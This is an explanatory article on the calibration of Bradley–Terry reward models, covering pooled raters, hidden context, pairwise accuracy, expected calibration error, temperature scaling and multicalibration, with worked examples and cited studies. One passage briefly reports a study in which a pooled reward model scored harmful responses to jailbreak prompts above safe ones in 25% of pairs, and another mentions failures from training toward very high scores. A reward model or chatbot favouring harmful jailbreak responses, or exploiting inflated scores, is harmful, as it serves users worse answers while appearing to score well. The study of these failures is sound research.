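# Checking the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models by rater, prompt category and time

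## Reward models, pooled raters and hidden context

A reward model, usually a language model with a numerical output, scores responses to prompts. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the responses people tend to choose get higher scores. The scores stand in for human judgement where asking a person each time would be too slow or expensive. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a training algorithm makes a chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

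The standard design uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the scores of two responses into the probability that people will prefer one to the other. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often people choose each response. For example, across many pairs where the model gives one response a 70% chance, people should choose that response about 70% of the time. A reward model can be calibrated over a whole dataset but not for a particular rater, kind of prompt or month.

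### The data

A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The minimal record holds the prompt, the responses and the choice. Some collectors also include a rater identifier and a date. LMSYS, the group behind the public voting site Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations dating from April to June 2023, each with an anonymised user identifier and a timestamp. The key fields that LMArena (2025) lists for a later release of 140,000 conversations include a session identifier but no user identifier. The session identifier is a poor substitute because sessions averaged fewer than one and a half votes each (around 70% of the votes were the first in their session).

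Other datasets are richer. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which two raters with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary raters separately judged each of 10,461 response pairs. The 227 raters made about 184 choices each on average. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from five countries and includes more than 2,500 sets of responses that were each judged by at least ten raters.

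Such overlap is unusual. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response in a training set typically enters only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 choices. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, by contrast, 130 language models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model has no such history for each response, so it has to work from the text. A single pair also usually has only one choice, which gives no frequency to compare with the predicted probability. Any calibration check therefore has to group many pairs, and whoever runs it has to decide which pairs to group.

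### From scores to probabilities

Ernst Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Applied to responses, with r(A) for the score of response A, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

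Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the model. For each comparison, the developer computes the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Training minimises the total loss over all comparisons, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. If a share q of raters would choose A, the average loss on that pair is smallest when the predicted probability of A is q. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to fit every pair would therefore learn the true proportions.

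Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability, since the formula contains only their difference. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, the data determine the scores only up to an additive constant. Reward-model comparisons normally involve two responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 3 on a cookery question and 1 on a legal question do not show that the cookery answer is better. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

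The size of a score difference within one prompt has a meaning, but how much it matters in use is debatable. Doubling every score leaves all rankings intact but turns the 69% above into 83%. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, because its job is to identify good responses. That is correct for best-of-N sampling, but in RLHF the size of the differences also matters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for drifting from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by a factor exponential in its score, then rescales the results to sum to one, so an inflated score difference produces an inflated change in behaviour.

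### What pooling leaves out

Written out for a dataset of n comparisons, the training loss is

Loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ)))), summed over i = 1, …, n

where xᵢ is the prompt of comparison i. The rater and the date appear nowhere in it. Someone could shuffle the rater identifiers at random, or delete them, and training would arrive at the same scores. A reward model fitted in this way to everybody's choices together is a pooled model. Halpern and colleagues describe the assumption behind it as one of interchangeable raters, whose conflicts count as noise around a common truth.

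Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions under which the Bradley–Terry formula holds. Each response has a fixed true value, which each rater perceives with a bias. The rater then picks whichever response seems better, with no further randomness. The difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, independently for every pair. Under these assumptions, 69% means that 69 raters in 100 would pick A.

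Independence is a strong assumption. It implies that a rater's bias on one pair is unrelated to the same rater's bias on the next, so knowing who is choosing would not help predict the choice. A rater who reliably favours long answers, or blunt ones, violates this assumption. The pooled loss cannot show this because it never links two choices by the same person.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not among the model's inputs. They write the value of a response as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context, while the reward model receives only a as input. The variable z can stand for the rater's identity, the day of the week, the aim the rater had in mind, or random error in judgement. Because the definition includes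 random error, almost all preference data contain hidden context, and the interesting cases are those where z has some structure to find.

Whether a variable is hidden also depends on what the prompt reveals, as the same researchers found with HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of its pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so models could infer the raters' aim from the prompt. To hide the aim, the researchers had a language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite aim, which made the hidden context partly artificial. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The model fitted to the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of pairs, against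 under 4% for a model fitted to the harmlessness data alone.

Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to express different values, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. Ordinary preference data may conceal this variation. When the researchers sampled four responses to a prompt from a language model in the usual way, only about 15% of the sets contained any that leaned towards traditional values. A religious and a secular rater may disagree about how a chatbot should console the bereaved, but their choices will not show it if both responses are secular.

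Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters want different things, a pooled model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that gives the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value to the raters, as an example from their proof shows, recast here with three groups of raters.

| Response | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
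|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, which raises B's Borda count above A's, and the pooled model ranks B first.

The reason is the training loss. Halpern and colleagues prove that, at the minimum of the loss, the average predicted probability that a response wins must equal the average rate at which it does win. The model therefore matches each response's overall win rate but can be wrong about individual pairs. In the example, with all three pairs equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives A a 46% chance against B, where the truth is 60%. It gives A 74% against C (truth 60%) and B 76% against C (truth 90%). Every prediction is off by 14 points, and more data would not reduce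 the error.

The theorem describes an idealised case in which every response can take any score and the comparisons are unlimited. Halpern and colleagues stress that the ranking also depends on which responses people compared. They cite a proof that when the model has to compute scores from shared features of the text, as real reward models do, the fitted model can rank two responses against the raters' unanimous preference.

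Hidden context also can't always be detected from the probabilities. Suppose one response is worth 0 to every rater, and another is worth either 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. The second response's average value is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but the raters split evenly in both, so a model that predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these two cases to prove that no method can always recover average value from choices alone. They propose detecting the disagreement with a model that outputs a distribution of rewards.

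### Pairwise accuracy

Most published evaluations of reward models report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the rater chose the higher-scoring response, and ignore the models' probabilities. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, scores models this way, and random guessing gets 50%. Malik and colleagues made its successor harder by requiring models to pick the one correct response from four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%.

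Accuracy is popular because it depends only on how a model ranks responses. It can therefore compare reward models whose scores run on different scales, and even language models that give a verdict without a probability. It also suits best-of-N sampling, where only the order matters. But multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, while the 69% from the earlier example becomes 99.97%. Malik and colleagues partly account for this with a benchmark section on questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there only if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones.

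Accuracy has a second weakness when raters disagree. If 69 out of 100 raters choose A, a model given no information about the rater cannot exceed 69% accuracy on such pairs. An accuracy of 69% may therefore reflect a poor model or disagreement among raters.

Suppose two raters each judge 1,000 pairs, and a pooled model gives the more detailed response a 70% chance of being chosen in every pair. The first rater picks the detailed response 900 times and the second picks it 500 times. The model looks calibrated over all 2,000 choices, since the detailed response was picked exactly 70% of the time, but its prediction is 20 points too low for the first rater and 20 points too high for the second. The first rater may value detail while the second does not, or the second may have been clicking at random. We can't tell which from these counts alone.

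## Calibration of a predicted preference

Let p be the predicted preference probability of response A over response B, and let y be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. A reward model is calibrated if, for every value q between 0 and 1,

P(y = 1 | p = q) = q

This condition extends the earlier 70% example to every probability. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Calibrated Preference Learning* as the two-item case of a family of definitions for predicted rankings. The condition applies only to score differences, so a developer who wants the chance that a single response is correct has to fit a separate conversion from score to probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

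Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the two responses come in random order, but it is useless for choosing between them. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant, as in the earlier examples, can spoil calibration without affecting accuracy.

### Which response comes first

Which response we label A is arbitrary. Swapping the labels turns p into 1 − p and y into 1 − y, so the residual, y − p, changes sign. If we assign the labels at random, the residuals cancel on average, and the mean prediction and the observed rate are both near 50%, however bad the model is.

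The opposite mistake is to leave the chosen response first in every pair, as many datasets store it. Then y is always 1, and the observed rate is 100% at every predicted probability.

The order therefore has to follow a rule that doesn't depend on the rater's choice. One option is to put the response with the higher model score first. All predictions are then at least 50%, and the observed rate is the pairwise accuracy. Another option is to order the responses by some feature, such as putting the longer one or the refusal first.

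A model can look calibrated when its favourite is listed first in each pair, but not when the longer response is. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model predicts a 70% chance that raters will choose the longer response, and they choose it in 600. In another 1,000 pairs it predicts a 70% chance for the shorter response, and raters choose that one in 800. With the favourite first, the average prediction is 70%, which matches the 1,400 of 2,000 pairs in which raters choose the favourite. With the longer response first, the average prediction is 50%, but raters choose the longer response in only 40% of pairs, so the model overestimates the longer response's chance by an average of 10 percentage points.

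*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests models on pairs of responses written to differ in one feature. The models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across all features, their preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper calls this conflict miscalibration, but the measure compares which response is preferred, not the probabilities. If a model predicts that 51% of people will prefer a response and 49% do, it counts as a conflict, although the prediction is off by only two percentage points.

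### Reliability diagrams and summary measures

A reliability diagram groups pairs into bins by the predicted probability that raters will choose the higher-scored response. For each bin, it plots the share of pairs in which raters chose that response against the average prediction. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

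When the response with a given feature is always listed first, some predictions fall below 50%. For those predictions, the meaning of being above or below the diagonal reverses. If the model predicts 20% and raters choose the response 30% of the time, the point lies above the diagonal because the prediction was too extreme.

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 pairs that the model did not see in training.

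| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Favourite chosen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 53.5% | 1.5 points |
| 60–70% | 200 | 65% | 60.5% | 4.5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 68.5% | 6.5 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 77.0% | 8.0 points |
| 90–100% | 200 | 95% | 88.5% | 6.5 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Here it is 5.4 points. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and chance alone keeps it above zero. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 2 points on a test of this size with these bins. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that the diagram can mislead when some bins hold few cases. For a bin of 100 pairs at 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points.

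The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². It needs no bins, and the order of the responses doesn't affect it. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. If we treat every prediction in a bin as equal to the bin's average, the model in the table scores 0.200. Only 0.003 of that comes from the calibration gaps. The rest comes from variation in the raters' choices within each bin, so a model may score worse on one dataset than on another just because the first dataset's raters disagree more.

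The calibration slope is the factor s that best fits the observed choices when the score difference d is multiplied by it:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × d))

Logistic regression without a constant term estimates s. For the table, s is about 0.70, so the score differences are too large. Multiplying them by 0.70 would turn a prediction of 75% into 68%. This correction is called temperature scaling, with a temperature of 1/s. *CalArena* (2026) describes it as probably the most widely used method of correcting a model's probabilities after training.

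A related method, Platt scaling, also adds a constant. When a feature determines the order of the responses in each preference pair, the constant measures how far the model over- or underrates that feature. If the order is random, the constant should be zero.

Temperature scaling can improve calibration without changing accuracy. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges of response pairs, with a second language model playing varied personas in place of human raters. For the judge Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling cut ECE from 12.9 to 8.3 points, while agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%.

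### Why the slope is 1 on the training data

Because training is logistic regression on score differences, the residuals on the training data satisfy a useful condition. Suppose the model can multiply all its scores by a common factor s, which it can do if its last layer is linear. With dᵢ for the score difference in pair i and σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the training loss as a function of that factor is

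L(s) = −Σ [yᵢ log σ(s dᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(s dᵢ))]

The derivative of L at s = 1 is −Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) dᵢ. If training has reached its optimum, rescaling the scores can't reduce the loss any further, so the derivative must be zero:

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) dᵢ = 0

The residuals, each multiplied by its score difference, sum to zero. The order of the two responses doesn't matter, because swapping them changes the sign of both the residual and the score difference and leaves their product unchanged. The calibration slope is the value of s that minimises the same loss, L. Since L is convex with a single minimum (unless all the score differences are zero), the slope on the training data is exactly 1.

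The derivation does not depend on the raters, so the pooled slope will be 1 whether they are careful, careless or sharply divided. In the earlier example, the model predicted that two raters would each pick the more detailed response 70% of the time, but one picked it 900 times out of 1,000 and the other 500. Every score difference is 0.85, and the residuals sum to +200 for the first rater and −200 for the second, so they cancel when pooled. The pooled slope is therefore 1, although the slope is 2.6 for the first rater alone and 0 for the second. Temperature scaling on the pooled choices would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

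Real training often departs from these conditions. Many developers add a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the scores and pushes the slope above 1. Stopping early can have the same effect if the scores are still growing. A network that can memorise every choice has no finite optimum, because the loss keeps falling as the scores grow. Its predictions on new pairs will usually be overconfident, with a slope below 1. A pooled slope on new data therefore reflects how training went, but a value of 1 is not evidence that the raters agree.

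The condition also fixes only one weighted sum, so a model can have a slope of 1 and still be overconfident about small score differences and underconfident about large ones. This is a reason to draw the diagram as well.

### Individual choices or majority votes

The definition of calibration does not specify whose choice y records. The usual reading is that each label is the choice of one person drawn at random from a population, and the probability to be predicted is the share of that population who prefer A. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) spells out this reading. Some developers instead ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority vote.

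These are different targets. If 65% of people prefer A, the probability that at least two out of three independent raters choose it is

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

If 65% of individual raters prefer one response in a pair, the majority of five raters will prefer it 76% of the time, and with more raters the figure approaches 100%. A model calibrated to majorities of three would predict 72% for this pair, seven points too high for an individual. Measured on individual choices, its calibration slope for this pair would be about 0.66. The error comes from majority voting, which hides part of the disagreement among raters, rather than from a fault in training.

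Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration error against majority labels is unsound when people disagree about the label. They imagine an oracle that knows exactly what share of people would give each label. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is lower wherever people disagree, and ECE counts the difference as an error. The oracle would have to misstate how people judge to reach an ECE of zero.

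Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The oracle, a perfect predictor because it used the actual vote shares, had the worst ECE, at 25 points. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had an ECE of 14 points, which temperature scaling cut to 3. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the prediction with the vote shares on each item separately. With two options, their main measure reduces to the absolute difference between p and the share of people who chose A. Temperature scaling barely helped on that measure. RoBERTa's average error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items had a nearly perfect prediction than before.

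Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the objection to majority labels but keep ECE. They score each prediction against labels drawn at random from the individual raters' answers, which gives the oracle an expected gap of zero. In an artificial dataset where raters split 70 to 30 on one group of items, temperature scaling on majority labels lowered the ECE against majority labels from 3.3 to 1.1 points but raised the ECE against individual labels from 6.3 to 9.6.

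This reply seems right for preference data, because the objection is to majority labels and doesn't apply to ECE measured on individual choices. Using individual choices is also practical, since most preference pairs have only one. On a set of images with about 51 labels each, Tao and colleagues found that a temperature fitted to a single random label per image gave an ECE of 1.5 points, as good as using all the labels. Fitting to majority labels gave 4.3 points. But a single label per pair doesn't allow the item-by-item check that Baan and colleagues want, and errors on different pairs can still cancel within a bin.

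When a question has a correct answer, calibration can also be measured against correctness. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), a 60% vote share is calibrated if 60% of the options that receive it are correct. A model can meet this standard and still mispredict how many people would choose an option, for instance when most people share a misconception.

### Calibration in published reward models

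Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic published an early study of calibration in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected the HH-RLHF data described earlier by having raters talk to chatbots and choose between two responses at each turn. For the calibration study, they held back 35% of the data instead of the usual 5%, to get better statistics.

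They plotted pairwise accuracy against the score difference between the higher- and lower-scoring responses, alongside the curve 1/(1 + exp(−d)) that a calibrated model would follow. This amounts to a reliability diagram with the higher-scoring response listed first in each pair and score differences on the horizontal axis. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, so raters chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted.

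The underconfidence may have arisen because the scores had not grown to their best scale, as Bai and colleagues typically trained for only one pass through the data. This is a simpler explanation than conflict between the two aims, which alone can't move the pooled slope on the training data away from 1 once training has reached its optimum.

Bai and colleagues cared about calibration because the scores were to serve as rewards in RLHF. If a chatbot reliably reaches a certain score, people should prefer it to a reference model at a predictable rate, provided that the raters represent the people who will use the chatbot and the scores stay within the tested range. The first condition matters because roughly 20 prolific raters had at one point supplied about 80% of the data, the pool of raters changed during the project, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters' choices only about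 63% of the time. The second matters because training towards much higher scores led to significant failures.

The good calibration was also measured only on pairs where raters had a fairly clear preference. Raters could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest preference. The same models would probably be overconfident on these near-ties.

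Recent studies cover more models, but several measure calibration against something other than the choices of individual people. Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, turning the scores of the four responses to each prompt into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Models with a low ECE tended to have high accuracy. This relationship was strongest for safety questions and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two categories because a small mistake can make an entire answer wrong. Their results concern the probability of being correct, so they do not show whether a 70% prediction matches the views of 70% of people.

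*WildReward* (2026) presents a reward model trained on users' reactions in real conversations without the Bradley–Terry loss. On the benchmark RM-Bench, it had an ECE of 2.8 points, against 8.8 for an older model, ArmoRM. The 2.8 was measured on half of the benchmark after Platt scaling on the other half. It shows how well the score differences can be converted into probabilities on similar questions, but is little evidence of the model's calibration before scaling. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) mostly tested reward models for simulated robots on choices generated by the Bradley–Terry formula itself. Such choices can't contain the disagreements between people that a pooled model misses. When they used crowdsourced human labels instead, none of the methods they compared predicted the labels well.

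The choice of calibration target also matters when repairing a model. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, used comments that five raters had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. Adjusting an existing model's probabilities to match the raters' distribution gave most of the benefit of retraining it on that distribution, and the result held on two further datasets covering abuse and irony. These models are classifiers, not reward models, but the adjustment works on output probabilities in both cases.

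Temperature scaling suits reward models because it divides every score by the same number, which leaves the scores usable. Histogram binning is more flexible. It replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin, so it can correct a model that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. But it gives all pairs in a bin the same probability, and the new probabilities for A against B, B against C and A against C may no longer fit any single set of scores. It is therefore suitable for reporting probabilities but awkward for RLHF, which needs a score for each response. It is no safer than temperature scaling if the labels are wrong. In the artificial dataset of Tao and colleagues, histogram binning on majority labels also raised the ECE against individual labels to more than 9 points.

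Temperature scaling adds no information about which pairs divide people. Li and colleagues compared it with retraining the Gemma judge on a reward based on the Brier score. Retraining gave a slightly higher ECE (8.8 points against 8.3), but it lowered the Brier score from 0.122 to 0.095 and raised agreement with the majority from 80.7% to 87.1%. Ranking the judges by ECE alone would put the temperature-scaled one first, even though its predictions are less informative.

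## Calibration within subgroups

Suppose we sort the choices in a dataset into groups, for example by rater, prompt category or month. A reward model is calibrated within group g if, for every predicted probability v that occurs there,

P(y = 1 | p = v, G = g) = v

where G is the group a choice belongs to. If this holds in every group, it also holds for the pooled data, because the pooled rate at each prediction is an average of the group rates. The reverse isn't true, as the earlier example of two raters showed.

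Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, distinguish calibration from a weaker property called sufficiency. A model is sufficient if, among pairs with the same prediction, raters prefer the predicted response equally often in every group, even if that rate differs from the prediction. For example, a model that predicts 80% where the true rate is 70% in every group is sufficient but not calibrated, and changing the prediction to 70% for every group fixes it. If the true rates differ between groups, no single new value can be right for all of them.

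### Errors that cancel

Suppose 70% of raters pick the longer response with probability 0.8 and the other 30% pick it with probability 0.3. All raters judge the same pairs, we list the longer response first, and nothing but length matters. The pooled rate is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

With enough data, a pooled model will predict a 0.65 probability that the rater picks the longer response in every pair. This is exactly right overall, but 15 points too low for the larger group and 35 points too high for the smaller one. The calibration slope is 2.2 for the larger group and −1.4 for the smaller one, whose members usually pick the response with the lower score. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a pooled model fits an average rater who need not match any individual, and here no rater picks the longer response 65% of the time.

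Pairwise accuracy would reveal this problem, since it is 80% in one group and 30% in the other. But accuracy does not always reveal a calibration gap. Suppose there are two equally large groups of raters and two equally common kinds of pair: close pairs, in which one response is slightly better, and clear pairs, in which one is much better. The size of the difference affects the choices of raters in group 1 but not those in group 2. We list the better response first in each pair.

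| Kind of pair | Prediction | Rate in group 1 | Rate in group 2 | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 67.5% | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Clear | 82.5% | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy is 75% in both groups and pooled calibration is perfect, yet every prediction is off by 7.5 points within each group. The average residual in each group is zero, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A calibration curve for each group would reveal it, as would the slopes, which are 1.14 in group 1 and 0.87 in group 2.

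A cruder model that predicts 75% for every pair would be calibrated in both groups, even though the raters haven't changed. Calibration in every group is therefore not evidence that the groups choose alike. The cruder model is calibrated in both only because it no longer distinguishes between the pairs on which they differ.

### Overlapping groups

A prompt can belong to several groups at once, such as coding questions, Spanish prompts and unusually long prompts. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. They wanted to prevent prediction algorithms from discriminating. For example, a lender could assign every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions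 would be calibrated for the community but unfair to the members who are likely to repay. They would not be multicalibrated if the collection also contained those members as a group.

The definition includes a tolerance α because nobody can learn exact probabilities from a finite sample. In each group, we may set aside at most a fraction α of the members. Among the remaining members with the same prediction, the average true probability must be within α of that prediction.

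*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) explains that recalibrating each group separately fails when groups overlap. Take 100 pairs from Spanish coding questions, 100 from other Spanish questions and 100 from English coding questions. The model predicts 60% for every pair, which is correct except for Spanish coding questions, where the true rate is 80%. The true rate is 70% among all Spanish questions and 70% among all coding questions, so both groups seem to need 10 more points. Applying both corrections gets Spanish coding questions right but leaves predictions for the other 200 pairs 10 points too high.

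The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues searches for a group and a predicted value at which the observed rate differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance, then shifts only those predictions by the difference. It rechecks after each shift and stops when no sufficiently large set of predictions needs another. The original version starts by predicting 50% for everyone, but the algorithm can also start from an existing model. In the example, it needs three shifts.

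| Step | Spanish coding | Other Spanish | English coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting predictions | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Raise Spanish pairs at 60% by 10 points | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Raise coding pairs at 70% by 10 points | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Lower Spanish pairs at 70% by 10 points | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The process must stop because every shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. Let p\* be the true probability for a pair, and suppose n predictions are too low by δ on average, so that Σ(p\* − p) = nδ. Raising them all by δ reduces the total squared error by

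Σ(p\* − p)² − Σ(p\* − p − δ)² = 2δ · nδ − nδ² = nδ²

In the example, the total squared error falls from 4 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. It can't go below zero, so the algorithm can make only a limited number of shifts larger than the tolerance. The same calculation shows why multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate. With real data, the algorithm estimates each gap from a sample, so it skips very small sets.

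For a finite collection of groups, about 1/ε³ choices are necessary and sufficient to reduce the multicalibration error to ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data. Okoroafor's version of the error also weights each gap by how many choices it affects. If a model is calibrated overall but 30 points too high for a group with 1% of the choices, the error for that group is only 0.6 points. Someone who cares about small groups of raters should also check the gap within each group.

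Okoroafor also proves that for some very large collections, measuring a given model's multicalibration error is computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated model. This isn't a problem for a short list of prompt categories, because we can check each one in turn. For reward models, a more practical drawback is that the shifted probabilities, like those from histogram binning, may not be consistent with any set of scores. Other methods, such as the one in *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026), aim for group calibration during training instead.

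### When calibration in every group is guaranteed

Let x be the model's input, meaning the prompt and the two responses in order, and let p\*(x) = P(y = 1 | x) be the true probability that a rater chooses the first response. Suppose that choices are independent of the group given the input, so that P(y = 1 | x, G) = p\*(x). Suppose also that the model predicts p\*(x) for every input. Then the model is calibrated in every group:

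P(y = 1 | p = v, G = g) = E[P(y = 1 | x, G) | p = v, G = g] = E[p\*(x) | p = v, G = g] = v

The first step averages the choice probability over all inputs in group g that receive the prediction v. The second step uses independence to replace that probability with p\*(x). The last step holds because p\*(x) equals v for every input in the average.

The proof holds even if groups judge different prompts. If the two assumptions hold, the model's predictions will be calibrated both for a rater who sees only medical questions and for one who sees only poems. So if a group has a calibration gap too large to be chance, at least one assumption is false. Either the model's predictions differ from the true probabilities, or people in different groups choose differently when given the same input.

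### Groups the model can and cannot see

Some groups are functions of the input. The prompt and responses determine whether a question is about medicine, whether one response is a refusal, and which response is longer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines its groups this way and gives medical questions as an example. Because the input determines the group, the independence assumption holds automatically. A gap therefore shows misfit, meaning the model had the information it needed but its prediction was wrong. More data, better training or the correction algorithm may close the gap.

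A gap in a prompt category is not direct evidence of hidden context, but hidden context can still cause one. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the model mispredicted every pair because the raters' combined choices fit no single set of scores.

The rater and the date are usually not functions of the input, because two people can judge the same pair, and the same pair can come up in different months. In the length example, a model would have to predict both 0.8 and 0.3 for the same input to be right for both types of rater. The correction algorithm can't make the model right for both types unless we add the rater type to the input.

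Bisharat and colleagues encountered this limit with EPIC, a dataset of irony judgements that records the raters' gender. Training a model to predict the full distribution of labels, rather than the majority label, brought it closer to the judgements of both men and women, but the difference in fit between the two groups remained. The model gave one prediction per text, so it couldn't reflect a disagreement between men and women about the same text.

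The input can also reveal a group indirectly, as the prompts in HH-RLHF revealed the raters' aim. Similarly, when Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt predicted people's incomes from census data, leaving gender and race out of the model made it only slightly less calibrated for these groups. They note that this depends on how well the remaining information predicts group membership. A prompt's language may reveal a rater's country, but a pair of responses in English reveals much less about who will judge it.

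They also show what more data can and can't fix. They compare a model with an ideal predictor that knows both the input and the group, and split the difference in Brier score into three parts:

- the error from training on limited data
- the error from a model that is too simple
- the variance between groups in the true probability, averaged over inputs

More data and a more flexible model can shrink the first two parts but not the variance between groups. In the length example, this variance is 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525. The researchers prove that the average calibration gap is at most four times the square root of the total difference in Brier score. In the length example, this bound is 0.92, while the actual average gap is 0.21. The bound is therefore useful mainly when the model is already close to the ideal predictor.

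### Different prompts or different raters

Model misfit alone can also produce a calibration gap in a hidden group. Suppose the model overestimates every rater's probability of choosing the longer response on coding questions by 10 percentage points. A rater who judges mostly coding questions will then have a large gap even if they choose the same way as other raters.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate these two explanations by comparing groups within "pockets" of similar cases. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Each pocket contains cases that the trees often sort together. On separate data, they measure the prediction model's average error in each pocket and the difference in error between groups within it. An error that affects everyone in a pocket suggests misfit,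 while a difference between its groups suggests that group membership matters.

They tested the method on synthetic data modelled on a healthcare algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The algorithm had no detectable overall error, but it underestimated illness in a third of the cases and overestimated it in the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it, so both explanations were partly right. In 15 of 17 simulations with an error planted in one demographic group, the method located the error better than the strongest alternative grouping did. Cases in the same pocket are similar but not identical, so a difference in inputs can still be mistaken for a difference between groups.

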